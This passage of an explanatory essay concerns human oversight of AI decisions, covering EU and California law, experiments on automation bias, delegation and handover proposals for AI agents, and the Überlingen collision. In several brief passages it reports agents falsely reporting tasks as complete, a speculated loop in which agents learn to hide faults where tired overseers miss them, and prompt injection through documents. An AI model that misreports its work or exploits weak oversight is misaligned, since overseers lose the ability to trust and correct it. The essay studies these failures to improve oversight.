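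The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, gives the fullest explanation of "meaningful" in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act. Under the guidance, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation and consider all the available data and additional factors. They need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

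Under that last rule, the bank that refuses 196 of 200 applicants must show that its officers assessed the cases, though the high rate of agreement is not itself a violation. By the same standard, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has not considered the data, and a case manager who loses her job for disagreeing lacks the authority to disagree. The bank's evidence would probably consist of notes, but an officer in a hurry can write "reviewed and agreed" without assessing the case.

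### Overseers under the EU AI Act

While the GDPR applies to decisions about individuals, the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems. Its oversight rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring, and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits are also high-risk, so a workplace version of the robot co-leader in the Lego experiments might fall under these rules if it assigned jobs that way.

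Article 14 obliges the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
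- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers.

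This division of duties makes sense because a developer can supply a stop button but cannot control how many cases an employer gives each overseer. Its weakness is that Article 26 does not mention time. An overseer with 300 reports a day could reasonably argue that "the necessary support" includes time, but she would have to persuade a regulator or a court.

These articles require an overseer who could influence the outcome, which is more than being present or signing off. They do not test whether the overseer actually influences it. A well-trained employee with full authority and a working stop button might accept everything the system proposes, and her employer could still meet most of the requirements. Overseers can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it, and the Act does not require anyone to measure whether they resist it.

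The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a train station. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are among the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

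The second person helps less when both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose the system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 of them. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only about four. But if the same 20 lookalikes fool both reviewers, the second review catches none of them. Reviewing "separately" should stop one reviewer from copying the other, but both still see the same blurred image and know that the system has declared a match. In Anthropic's coding experiment, adding human testers to the automated checker also caught very few extra dangerous commands.

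Deployers have not yet had to comply with most of these duties. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

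### Firing decisions in California

California's 2026 legislation against firing workers on an AI's decision alone raises the same problem as the word "solely" in the GDPR. If a manager signs a list of dismissals that a program drew up, the program has not literally acted alone. Whether such a ban protects workers depends on what the manager has to do before signing.

An earlier California bill, SB 7, would have prohibited employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied "primarily" on such a system, a human reviewer would have had to examine the system's output and gather other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the worker's personnel file or accounts from witnesses. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that it placed broad restrictions on even harmless tools.

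The duty to gather other information is a stronger test than a duty to review the output. For example, if a warehouse program recommends dismissing a packer because her speed has fallen by 30 per cent, a manager who examines only the output will find that the figure is correct. If he also has to speak to her supervisor, he may learn that she spent the month training new colleagues. He then has information that the program lacked, which gives him his own reason to overrule it. But the bill would not have required him to give that information any particular weight.

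### Evidence on mandated oversight

All these laws assume that a suitable person, given the chance, will catch the machine's mistakes. The legal scholar Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Of the 41 policies he examined, some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that a human keeps discretion, and some require the human's contribution to be meaningful. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what any of these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and often fail to judge how accurate an algorithm is.

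He also objects that such policies can do harm. If a human overseer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, an agency may adopt a system that it would otherwise have had to reject. The overseer can also become a moral crumple zone for the agency and the developer.

More recent experiments support his doubts about what people can do. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow recommendations from a system that discriminated as from one programmed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that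 overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

These people were experienced in their own fields, the kind of overseers Article 26 describes. They may have struggled because discrimination is almost invisible in a single case. Each recommendation to hire a man over a woman can look reasonable, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of decisions. An overseer who sees cases one by one could satisfy every item in Article 14 and still miss the pattern. Someone else could find it by analysing the system's results as a whole, without overseeing any single decision.

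Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *No Thoughts Just AI*. In their experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, they selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could be swayed. The participants had no real vacancy to fill and nobody to answer to, so the effect may differ in size in a company. But it is still a problem for any legal test that relies on the reviewer's own account, because she may sincerely report that she ignored the AI even if it influenced her.

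Overseers do sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines call screeners at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The screeners decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, and a program gave each report a risk score. A technical fault meant that the program showed the screeners some wrong scores. They were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding the program required a supervisor's approval.

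These screeners had their own information from the call and the agency's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the family. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved most of the dangerous commands, had little to go on besides the command itself. The tasks and the people were very different, so the comparison is loose, but it favours laws that direct the reviewer to other evidence, as SB 1120 and the vetoed SB 7 do, over laws that only require a review of the output.

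The effort of disagreeing also affects how well people catch an AI's errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions for labelling images. Some only had to flag an error, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to make corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it.

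A company can therefore weaken human oversight, even if reviewers keep their formal authority, by requiring a written justification only when they disagree with the system. Auditors may welcome this rule because it documents every departure from the system, but it also makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. Agreeing would save less work if reviewers had to give reasons either way, or record their own judgement before seeing the system's output. None of the laws described here directly addresses this imbalance, although a regulator could treat it as a sign that human involvement is not meaningful.

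The experiments measure how people behave as overseers, not what the legal duties achieve. No participant faced a fine, an angry applicant or a court, and no study compared organisations under such a duty with similar ones without one. A law could also help by making automation more expensive. If SB 1120 forces an insurer to spend $200 on a doctor's time to reject a $135 claim, the insurer may pay the claim instead, which benefits the patient even if the doctor would have agreed with the software.

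Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan. This would be slow, and an agency might find it hard to test overseers before the system is in use. But had Cigna faced this requirement at the start, a trial with a few hundred deliberately mistaken denials would have shown whether doctors signing in batches could catch any of them.

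## Proposals for stating who decides and who answers

A law can require that someone be able to overrule a machine, but the organisation usually has to work out which decisions the machine may make, when it must hand them back to a person and who answers for each. Two proposals from early 2026 try to settle these questions in advance. Nobody has tested either as a whole, so it helps to compare them with an older arrangement in which airline pilots must follow a machine's instructions.

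### A procedure for handing over a task

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, set out a procedure for delegating work to AI agents, which may then delegate parts of it to other agents or to people. All three work at Google DeepMind. Suppose a museum asks its own agent, A, to have an exhibition catalogue translated into Polish. The procedure would run roughly as follows:

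1. Divide the task. A splits the work until someone can check the result of each part. "A good translation" is too vague, so A separates the names and dates, which a program can compare with the original, from the style, which it leaves to a human editor.
2. Find someone to do each part. Agents and people bid for the work, and A checks their credentials and past performance. A contract then fixes the limits of the job, how often to report, and what the museum owes if it cancels.
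3. Give permissions. The translating agent may read the catalogue but not change the museum's website. In riskier work, access lasts only as long as the task and may need a person's approval.
4. Monitor the work. A can look only at results, or also at the steps along the way, which costs more but suits long or critical tasks.
5. Verify the result. A checks it directly or pays an outside auditor, and releases the payment only afterwards.
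6. Take the task back if necessary. If an agent overspends, stops responding or fails a check, A can give the work to another. This can happen automatically when the failure is reversible. When it is irreversible and critical, the work must stop or go to a person.

Under the first step, A may delegate a part only if someone can verify the result. But checking each part separately can miss problems in the whole. Each catalogue entry might be accurate even though the catalogue uses three different Polish words for the same painting technique. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that the procedure is too burdensome for short, simple and unimportant tasks, which could be delegated without it.

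### Accountability along a chain of agents

Suppose agent B wins the translation job and hires agent C to convert the dates, and C gets 40 of them wrong. Each agent is liable for its subcontractors' work. The museum's agent has a contract only with B, so it holds B liable, and B can then claim against C. B also has to check C's work and pass on a signed record of the check.

In a long chain of delegation, the museum cannot follow every link. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human to renew its authority.

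A signed record proves who made a check, but not how carefully. An AI agent also cannot bear consequences as a person or company can, so the chain works only if somebody with money and legal standing is behind each agent. The proposal partly deals with this by having agents put down a deposit that they lose if they fail. In one example, an agent bids $5 for a job and deposits 50 cents. A deposit that small might discourage careless bids, but it would not cover the cost of reprinting a catalogue, and somebody would still have to explain to the museum's director what went wrong.

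### People who are there only to take the blame

Tomašev and colleagues warn that an organisation might put a human expert in such a chain merely to absorb liability, making her a moral crumple zone. The museum would be doing this if it asked an editor who reads no Polish to sign off the finished catalogue, because she could reject it but would have no way of knowing whether she should.

They propose making approval take more effort when the uncertainty or the stakes are high, for example by asking for a written reason, and letting routine steps proceed without approval. This might help an editor who reads Polish but has stopped paying attention, though it would not help one who cannot read the text. It also relies on the system recognising when it is uncertain, and the same paper notes that current models tend to be overconfident even when wrong.

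The firebreak can create the same problem. An agent that stops and asks for renewed authority passes the decision to someone who may know much less about what happened further down the chain. If she approves because she sees no alternative, she becomes liable without gaining control. Making the company behind the agent accept full liability protects her better, though the company would presumably charge for it.

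The proposal is more precise about who owes what to whom than about when people should step in. It gives no figures for how critical a task must be before it needs human approval, or how far an agent's reputation must fall before it loses access. Two short code samples show how a contract could specify the evidence of completion and how an agent could submit a bid. Tomašev and colleagues call their examples "merely illustrative" and report no experiments.

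They also compared their requirements with protocols that agents already use and found gaps. Under A2A, which lets agents communicate with each other, a task counts as complete once an agent marks it complete, with no further check. MCP, which connects models to tools and data, gives an agent either full use of a tool or none, so it has no built-in way to allow reading but forbid changes.

### Stating who leads at each moment

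An arrangement made at the start of a task may no longer work halfway through. *Human–AI Handovers* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calls for a "transition logic", an account of who leads at each moment, why leadership changes and who is then accountable.

Without one, the preprint argues, organisations can fail in two opposite ways. Over-control means keeping people in charge even where the AI has proved better, as it did at dividing the photographs in the experiment by Fügener and colleagues. Under-control means giving a machine authority without specifying when it must return that authority. The preprint's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its designers had replaced physical safety locks with software, and the operators had no signal that the machine had entered a dangerous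 state.

A remedy for one failure can cause the other. A hospital that makes a radiologist approve every scan may slow down diagnoses the AI would get right, while one that drops the requirement altogether may have no way of noticing when the AI goes wrong. The preprint therefore proposes moving between four arrangements:

- A person decides and the AI advises.
- The AI decides and acts unless a person overrides it.
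- The two decide together by an agreed method.
- Either one halts the process until someone has resolved a problem.

Four kinds of event can trigger a change: the AI outperforms people by a set margin, a case needs knowledge of its context, the possible harm exceeds a limit, or a legal or ethical rule requires a person.

In the preprint's main example, a radiologist at first decides on every chest X-ray. An audit of 500 routine cases then shows that the AI is 8 per cent more accurate than radiologists when its confidence is above 95 per cent. From then on, the AI's diagnosis of such cases stands unless the radiologist overrides it within 60 seconds. One day the AI is 97 per cent confident in its diagnosis of a patient whose records show unusual past symptoms. The system suspends the diagnosis and returns the case to the radiologist.

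The AI needs a bigger advantage to gain the lead than to keep it, so that leadership doesn't keep switching back and forth. It might take over when it is 7 points more accurate and give up the lead only when its advantage falls to 3 points. At 5 points, whoever is already leading continues. A timer triggers a mandatory human review after a set period, and a log records who led, what triggered the change, which limits applied and what each party did.

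The 60-second window is a clear rule, but it can still be unfair. If 120 scans arrive in an hour, the radiologist has an average of 30 seconds for each, however long the window stays open. *Human–AI Handovers* holds her accountable if she fails to override a detectable error, and the designers if the system fails to give a signal it should have given. This division is sensible only if "detectable" means detectable in the time she had. The log should therefore also record how many cases were waiting for her.

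The preprint derives ten predictions and suggests how to test each, but reports no tests. The most basic prediction is that shifting authority from case to case leads to better decisions than keeping roles fixed. If that is false, the triggers and timers add complexity for little benefit. Whoever sets the triggers also decides how much power the AI gets, so the preprint recommends a committee that includes frontline staff and, where possible, members of the public whom the decisions affect.

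### A machine that pilots must obey

Aviation already has a working transition logic for one decision. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a type of airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), tracks other aircraft through their transponders and calculates how soon each will be at its closest. The US Federal Aviation Administration's accident study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains how TCAS works above 20,000 feet.

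When less than 48 seconds remain, TCAS issues a traffic advisory. The pilots should look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that the aircraft move apart. The pilots still fly the aircraft, but the designers expected them to respond within five seconds and without asking the air traffic controller.

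On the night of 1 July 2002, the pilots of two aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany followed different authorities. A Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed. The only controller on duty in Zurich was dividing his attention between two screens about ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning on his radar. It had also disabled the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him.

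*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs what happened next. The controller told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed the instruction. In the Tupolev, a co-pilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

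The controller, who did not know about either TCAS instruction, repeated his order. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, although it was on their left. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before impact, while he was busy at the other screen. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

Both crews were following their training. The Boeing operator had based its manual on American guidance to follow TCAS even when it conflicted with the controller's instructions. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. The manufacturer's guide could support either reading, because it called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control but also stressed the need to follow TCAS when a controller's instructions contradicted it.

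The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both descended. According to the FAA, they would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They would probably also have missed each other if both had obeyed the controller, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

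A near-collision in January 2001 had served as a warning. A Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew followed his instruction rather than the one from their TCAS, while a DC-10 descended as its own TCAS had instructed. The 747 dived abruptly and avoided a collision, but the dive seriously injured nine people on board.

### The rule after Überlingen

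Soon after the collision, the UK CAA (2002), Britain's aviation regulator, reminded operators to follow a resolution advisory over a conflicting instruction from a controller. It still let pilots disregard an advisory if they had visually identified the other aircraft and decided they did not need to change course. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, strengthened its rules from November 2003. The current version in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

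Accountability also moves when a pilot follows a resolution advisory. *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, explains that once the pilot reports the advisory or leaves the assigned course to follow it, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others that the manoeuvre affects, but later resumes responsibility. The rule therefore specifies who leads, what triggers the change and what the person who gives up the lead is no longer accountable for.

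EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes a case in which the rule worked. A controller's instructions to two airliners conflicted with those from TCAS. Both crews followed TCAS and told the controller, who gave no further instructions. The aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles horizontally.

Even when a rule is clear, some people may not know that it has come into force. The controller still depends on the pilots to report an advisory while they are busy following it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller working position* (2014) describes simulations of a system that informs controllers automatically. The system was feasible, but the simulations did not establish whether it improved safety.

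### Why the comparison with AI agents is limited

TCAS suits this rule because its task is narrow and urgent. It chooses among a few vertical manoeuvres, and pilots who stopped to discuss its choice could run out of time to carry it out. Everyone involved wants the same result. The system also has more accurate altitude data than the controller's radar, and engineers have revised it over decades of use. For instance, they replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed" with "level off" after finding that pilots sometimes moved the wrong way in response to the old wording.

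An AI agent that recommends a supplier has many more options, and people may disagree about which is best. Hidden instructions in a document it reads could manipulate it, and its developer may replace the underlying model within months, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Most importantly, its users usually have time to check its recommendation. A rule against second-guessing makes sense when checking is more dangerous than obeying, but it would remove a useful safeguard from decisions that can wait.

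Another difference is that disagreement itself was dangerous at Überlingen, because the two crews made opposite choices. A manager who rejects an agent's recommendation does not usually cause harm just by disagreeing. Überlingen is therefore a strong argument for making everyone follow the same rule, but only a weak one for letting the machine decide.

### A procurement team with an AI agent

Consider an invented procurement team of five people: a head, two buyers, a contract manager and a finance officer. They work with an AI agent that can search for suppliers, compare bids and place orders. The team could agree on the following division:

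| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Can the team undo it? | What returns control to a person | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier search | The agent | A buyer chooses the shortlist | Yes, until bidding closes | The agent finds fewer than three suppliers, or a spot check finds one it missed | The buyer |
| Small orders, up to $500 | The agent | The agent, using approved suppliers | Usually, by returning the goods | A price rise above 10 per cent, new bank details, or monthly spending of $20,000 | The head, for the limits; a buyer, for any order referred to her |
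| Large contracts | A buyer, with the agent's comparison of bids | The head, with the finance officer's agreement | Only at a cost after signing | A person always decides; a disputed figure sends the comparison back to a buyer | The head |
| Contract termination | The contract manager, using delivery records from the agent | The head, after hearing the supplier | Rarely | A person always decides, and the agent cannot send the notice | The head |

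The agent gets the most authority over small orders because the team can easily check them and reverse most of them. Even if every order in a month were wrong, the limits would keep the agent from spending more than $20,000 before a person had to step in. Without the monthly limit, the agent could split a $3,000 purchase into six orders of $500.

Supplier search needs more care than it seems to. A buyer cannot choose a company she has never heard of, so an agent that leaves out good suppliers has real authority over the shortlist even though she formally decides. Mistakes are easy to undo only if somebody notices them, so once a month a buyer could search for suppliers herself before looking at the agent's list.

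The last column keeps blame from falling on whoever happens to be on duty. If the agent buys the wrong printer paper within its limits, the head has to explain why she set those limits. If the agent refers an order to a buyer because the bank details have changed, and the buyer approves it, she has to explain her approval, provided she had time to check.

Even with the table, the head may not understand the comparison of bids well enough to refuse a large contract, and any law that requires a human decision still applies.

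The team's other rules must also match the table. If the purchasing policy requires a buyer to approve every order above $250, but the software lets the agent spend up to $500, two people can each follow a written rule and disagree about who should have checked a $400 order. The Tupolev and Boeing crews had the same problem. The simplest solution is to set the software's permissions from the table and correct the policy to match.

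### Speed and drift

Some of these rules slow the team down, but reviewing everything would be slower. If the agent places 600 small orders a month and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 100 hours. If the triggers refer 5 per cent of them to a buyer, she spends five hours checking 30 orders. A fixed rule can also save time by settling an argument beforehand, as one could have done in the Tupolev's cockpit.

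The team may still miss a bargain, such as a $700 offer that expires before a buyer can approve it. If this happens often, the team can raise the limit, but it should not let the agent ignore the limit whenever it finds a good price. Tomašev and colleagues expect that competing agents will be tempted to skip expensive checks to become faster or cheaper. They therefore recommend making checks mandatory for some kinds of task, such as financial transactions.

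The second part of the objection, that people will stop following the rules, is harder to answer, because this has happened even in aviation, which is strictly regulated. The BFU found that managers in Zurich had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested. After the new rule, some pilots gave TCAS too much authority. *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes crews who ignored controllers after a traffic advisory, although only a resolution advisory allows this. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, warned in *SIB 2013-11R1* that pilots might also give TCAS too little authority, by reading some manuals as permission to disregard a resolution advisory based on what they could see.

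Drift might begin in the procurement team when someone doubles the agent's spending limit for a busy December and forgets to restore it. Software can prevent this by ending every exception after two weeks unless the head renews it. The team can also review the limits every few months, as *Human–AI Handovers* recommends, and check how often each trigger returned a decision to a person and what that person did.

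As with approval requests in coding agents, a high approval rate would not by itself show that the buyers had stopped reading.

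## Proposals for making and testing an effective overseer

The procurement team's table names a buyer to check an unusual order, but she may not be able to recognise a bad one. Meaningful human oversight is oversight by someone with the knowledge, time, power and motive to change the outcome. Several proposals describe what this requires, and some suggest how to measure whether a particular overseer achieves it.

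### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed their account for the debate on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. The two philosophers argue that a person lacks such control if she is present but only presses a button whenever a light goes on, or if she has a real effect on events but misjudges what the system can do.

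Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. Their example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. If a farmer used this classifier to lock a gate against wolves, tracking would fail because the gate would respond to snow instead of the wolves the farmer cares about. It would fail even if the classifier's engineer could find out how it works and accepted that people would hold her responsible for its mistakes.

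The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Tracing fails here, even on a mission where the weapon responds to everything the commanders care about, because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

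On this account, a person can control a system without approving each of its actions. Changing the system's surroundings can also improve tracking. For example, if automated cars cannot safely deal with cyclists, a city could give the cars their own lane. However, control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who deliberately carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot obey the laws of war meets both conditions and is culpable.

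Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice, such as a drunk driver's decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check feasible. An overseer who learns on her first day that she will have a few seconds per case therefore has a reason to object before anything goes wrong. If her employer concealed the workload, the employer is responsible.

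### Four conditions for an overseer

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions that an individual overseer must meet to reduce risk. The cases in the table are based on their examples, with details added so that only one condition fails in each.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | A case in which only this fails |
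|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would make a difference | A supervisor sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button at once, but the button is broken |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the system, the risk and the remedy | A doctor can overrule a diagnostic system but knows too little about the disease to notice a wrong diagnosis |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | An expert with working controls watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, but so little happens that her mind wanders |
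| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | A racist who oversees a university's admissions system deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour |

Real failures are rarely this tidy. Once the expert's mind wanders, for instance, she soon stops knowing what the vehicles are doing as well.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) is morally responsible for the risk, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. On this view, the supervisor with the broken button is not responsible for the injury, but the admissions overseer is fully responsible, even though his oversight is worse than none. An organisation that blames someone who failed to meet one of these conditions through no fault of her own is using her as a moral crumple zone.

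People without real power seem to recognise that they lack it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Outsiders may still assume that an overseer without real power was free to decide, as participants in the loan experiments tended to.

The definition deliberately leaves open how much knowledge or power is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions system require different amounts. It is therefore useful as a checklist for finding out why oversight failed, but it can't reliably predict whether oversight will succeed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job. A stimulating task helps the overseer stay attentive, and satisfying work may encourage good intentions,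 though not in someone who already means harm.

### Overseeing an agent that is too fast to review

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that involving a person does not guarantee that she is effective, particularly if the system works much faster and at a much larger scale than she can. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, conclude that the overseer of such an agent must do much of her work before the agent starts. Two of them, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, also helped write the four conditions.

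Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent sorts her messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she reviewed every item, she would save no time. But decisions that are each reasonable can add up to a pattern she would reject. Suppose the agent receives 200 meeting requests in a week, 40 of them from students, and declines 30, 18 of them from students. It has turned down 45 per cent of the students' requests and less than 8 per cent of the rest. Each refused student had asked at short notice for a time that was already taken, so no single refusal looks wrong, but the head would never have agreed to neglect her students.

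A human secretary would probably learn from conversation that students matter to her. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent cannot be relied on to pick this up, so she has to write it down in what they call a normative agenda. For this agent, the agenda might contain:

- purposes, such as answering routine messages within a day;
- limits on its authority, such as a ban on forwarding unpublished manuscripts;
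- considerations to weigh when no rule settles the case, such as the importance of supervising students;
- triggers for returning a decision to her, such as a second refusal to the same student.

The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, she examines patterns in its actions and revises the agenda, and the cycle repeats. She still decides individual cases when a trigger returns them to her. This is similar to the transition logic in *Human–AI Handovers*, but the proposal adds a regular search for harm that no trigger caught.

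Under this proposal, the overseer therefore spends her time asking whether the agenda protects the people it should, rather than whether each refusal was justified. For this to work, the agenda must be able to express reasons that have exceptions, as well as fixed rules. The agent's records must be short enough to read in practice, and the overseer's revisions must take effect before the next inspection.

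Baum and colleagues hold that she must answer to a neglected student even if her agenda was sensible and she could not have foreseen the harm. Answering here means explaining and justifying, and does not imply blame. She deserves blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse, for example if she carelessly left the students out or never inspected the results. If she wrote a clear agenda and the agent did not follow it, the supplier must answer for that failure.

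This is a philosophical account, and nobody has tested whether people can write such agendas or notice the patterns. It covers one person supervising agents, so it does not settle who is accountable when a team shares an agent. Inspection also comes too late for the students the agent has already turned away, so irreversible actions need a trigger or a ban. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could turn into paperwork that gives an illusion of control. They think current agents probably do not meet the requirements, partly because researchers have found agents reporting unfinished tasks as complete. They would postpone deployment for high-risk uses that need this kind of oversight until agents meet the requirements.

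### Oversight that weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that an overseer who is competent today will not stay competent, because "oversight degrades the overseer". The proposals above all assume that her competence will last. The paper extends Bainbridge's point about fading skills to AI agents.

The overseer uses the agent to get her own work done and is also supposed to guard against its mistakes. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them, and most of its requests are routine, so she falls into quick, habitual judgement. People do not easily switch to slow, careful thinking in the middle of a task. Her own skills also fade from disuse.

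Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could make itself worse. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how users respond. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, 20 of them seriously flawed, and the overseer approves all 80 sound ones. When she is alert, she rejects 15 of the flawed plans, so 5 of the 85 she approves are flawed (about 6 per cent). When she is tired, she rejects only 3, so 17 of the 97 she approves are flawed (about 18 per cent). If the developer treats each approval as a sign of good work, the share of flawed plans among those rewarded is about three times as high when she is tired.

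Training could then favour whatever gets a tired person to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These would make careful review even less likely, so the next round of feedback would be worse. This could happen without the developer intending it. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss and limit its faults to those.

The paper argues a position and reports no experiment. It calls the loop "potential" and does not measure it in a deployed agent. A developer could weaken the loop by checking approvals against independent evidence before training on them. Much of the research the paper cites on lost skills concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as students writing essays, rather than people who oversee agents. In Anthropic's coding study, testers got worse during sessions, which suggests tiredness that may pass overnight rather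 than a lasting loss of skill. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that overseeing agents makes people permanently worse at it.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues collect more than twenty remedies, some for the developers of agents and others for the organisations that use them. The table covers six of the main ones.

| Remedy | How it should help | Evidence |
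|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | The agent's answer cannot shape a judgement that the overseer has already made | Experiments on similar methods with AI advice, though not with agents |
| Batch review | The overseer sees related actions together and faces fewer interruptions | No reported test |
| Planted errors | A missed error reveals that attention or skill has slipped | Anthropic's study shows they can measure attention, but not that they improve it |
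| Rotation | A change of task, or a spell without AI, limits fatigue and dependence | Research from 1996 on automated systems, long before AI agents |
| Unaided practice | The overseer keeps the skill she needs to judge the agent's work | Bainbridge's argument, but no reported test |
| Separating the overseer from those who gain by approval | She has no personal reason to let an error pass | No reported test |

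Recording one's own view first has the best experimental support. It is a cognitive forcing function, a method that makes people think about a case before they accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which such methods reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. The benefit was greatest for people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. The experiment also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it, so an organisation that chose its tools by user satisfaction might reject the safer one.

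The method takes time because the overseer has to work through each case herself. This may be acceptable for a loan decision or a diagnosis. But it would cancel most of the benefit of delegating to an agent that takes hundreds of small steps, so it makes sense there only for the few steps that matter most.

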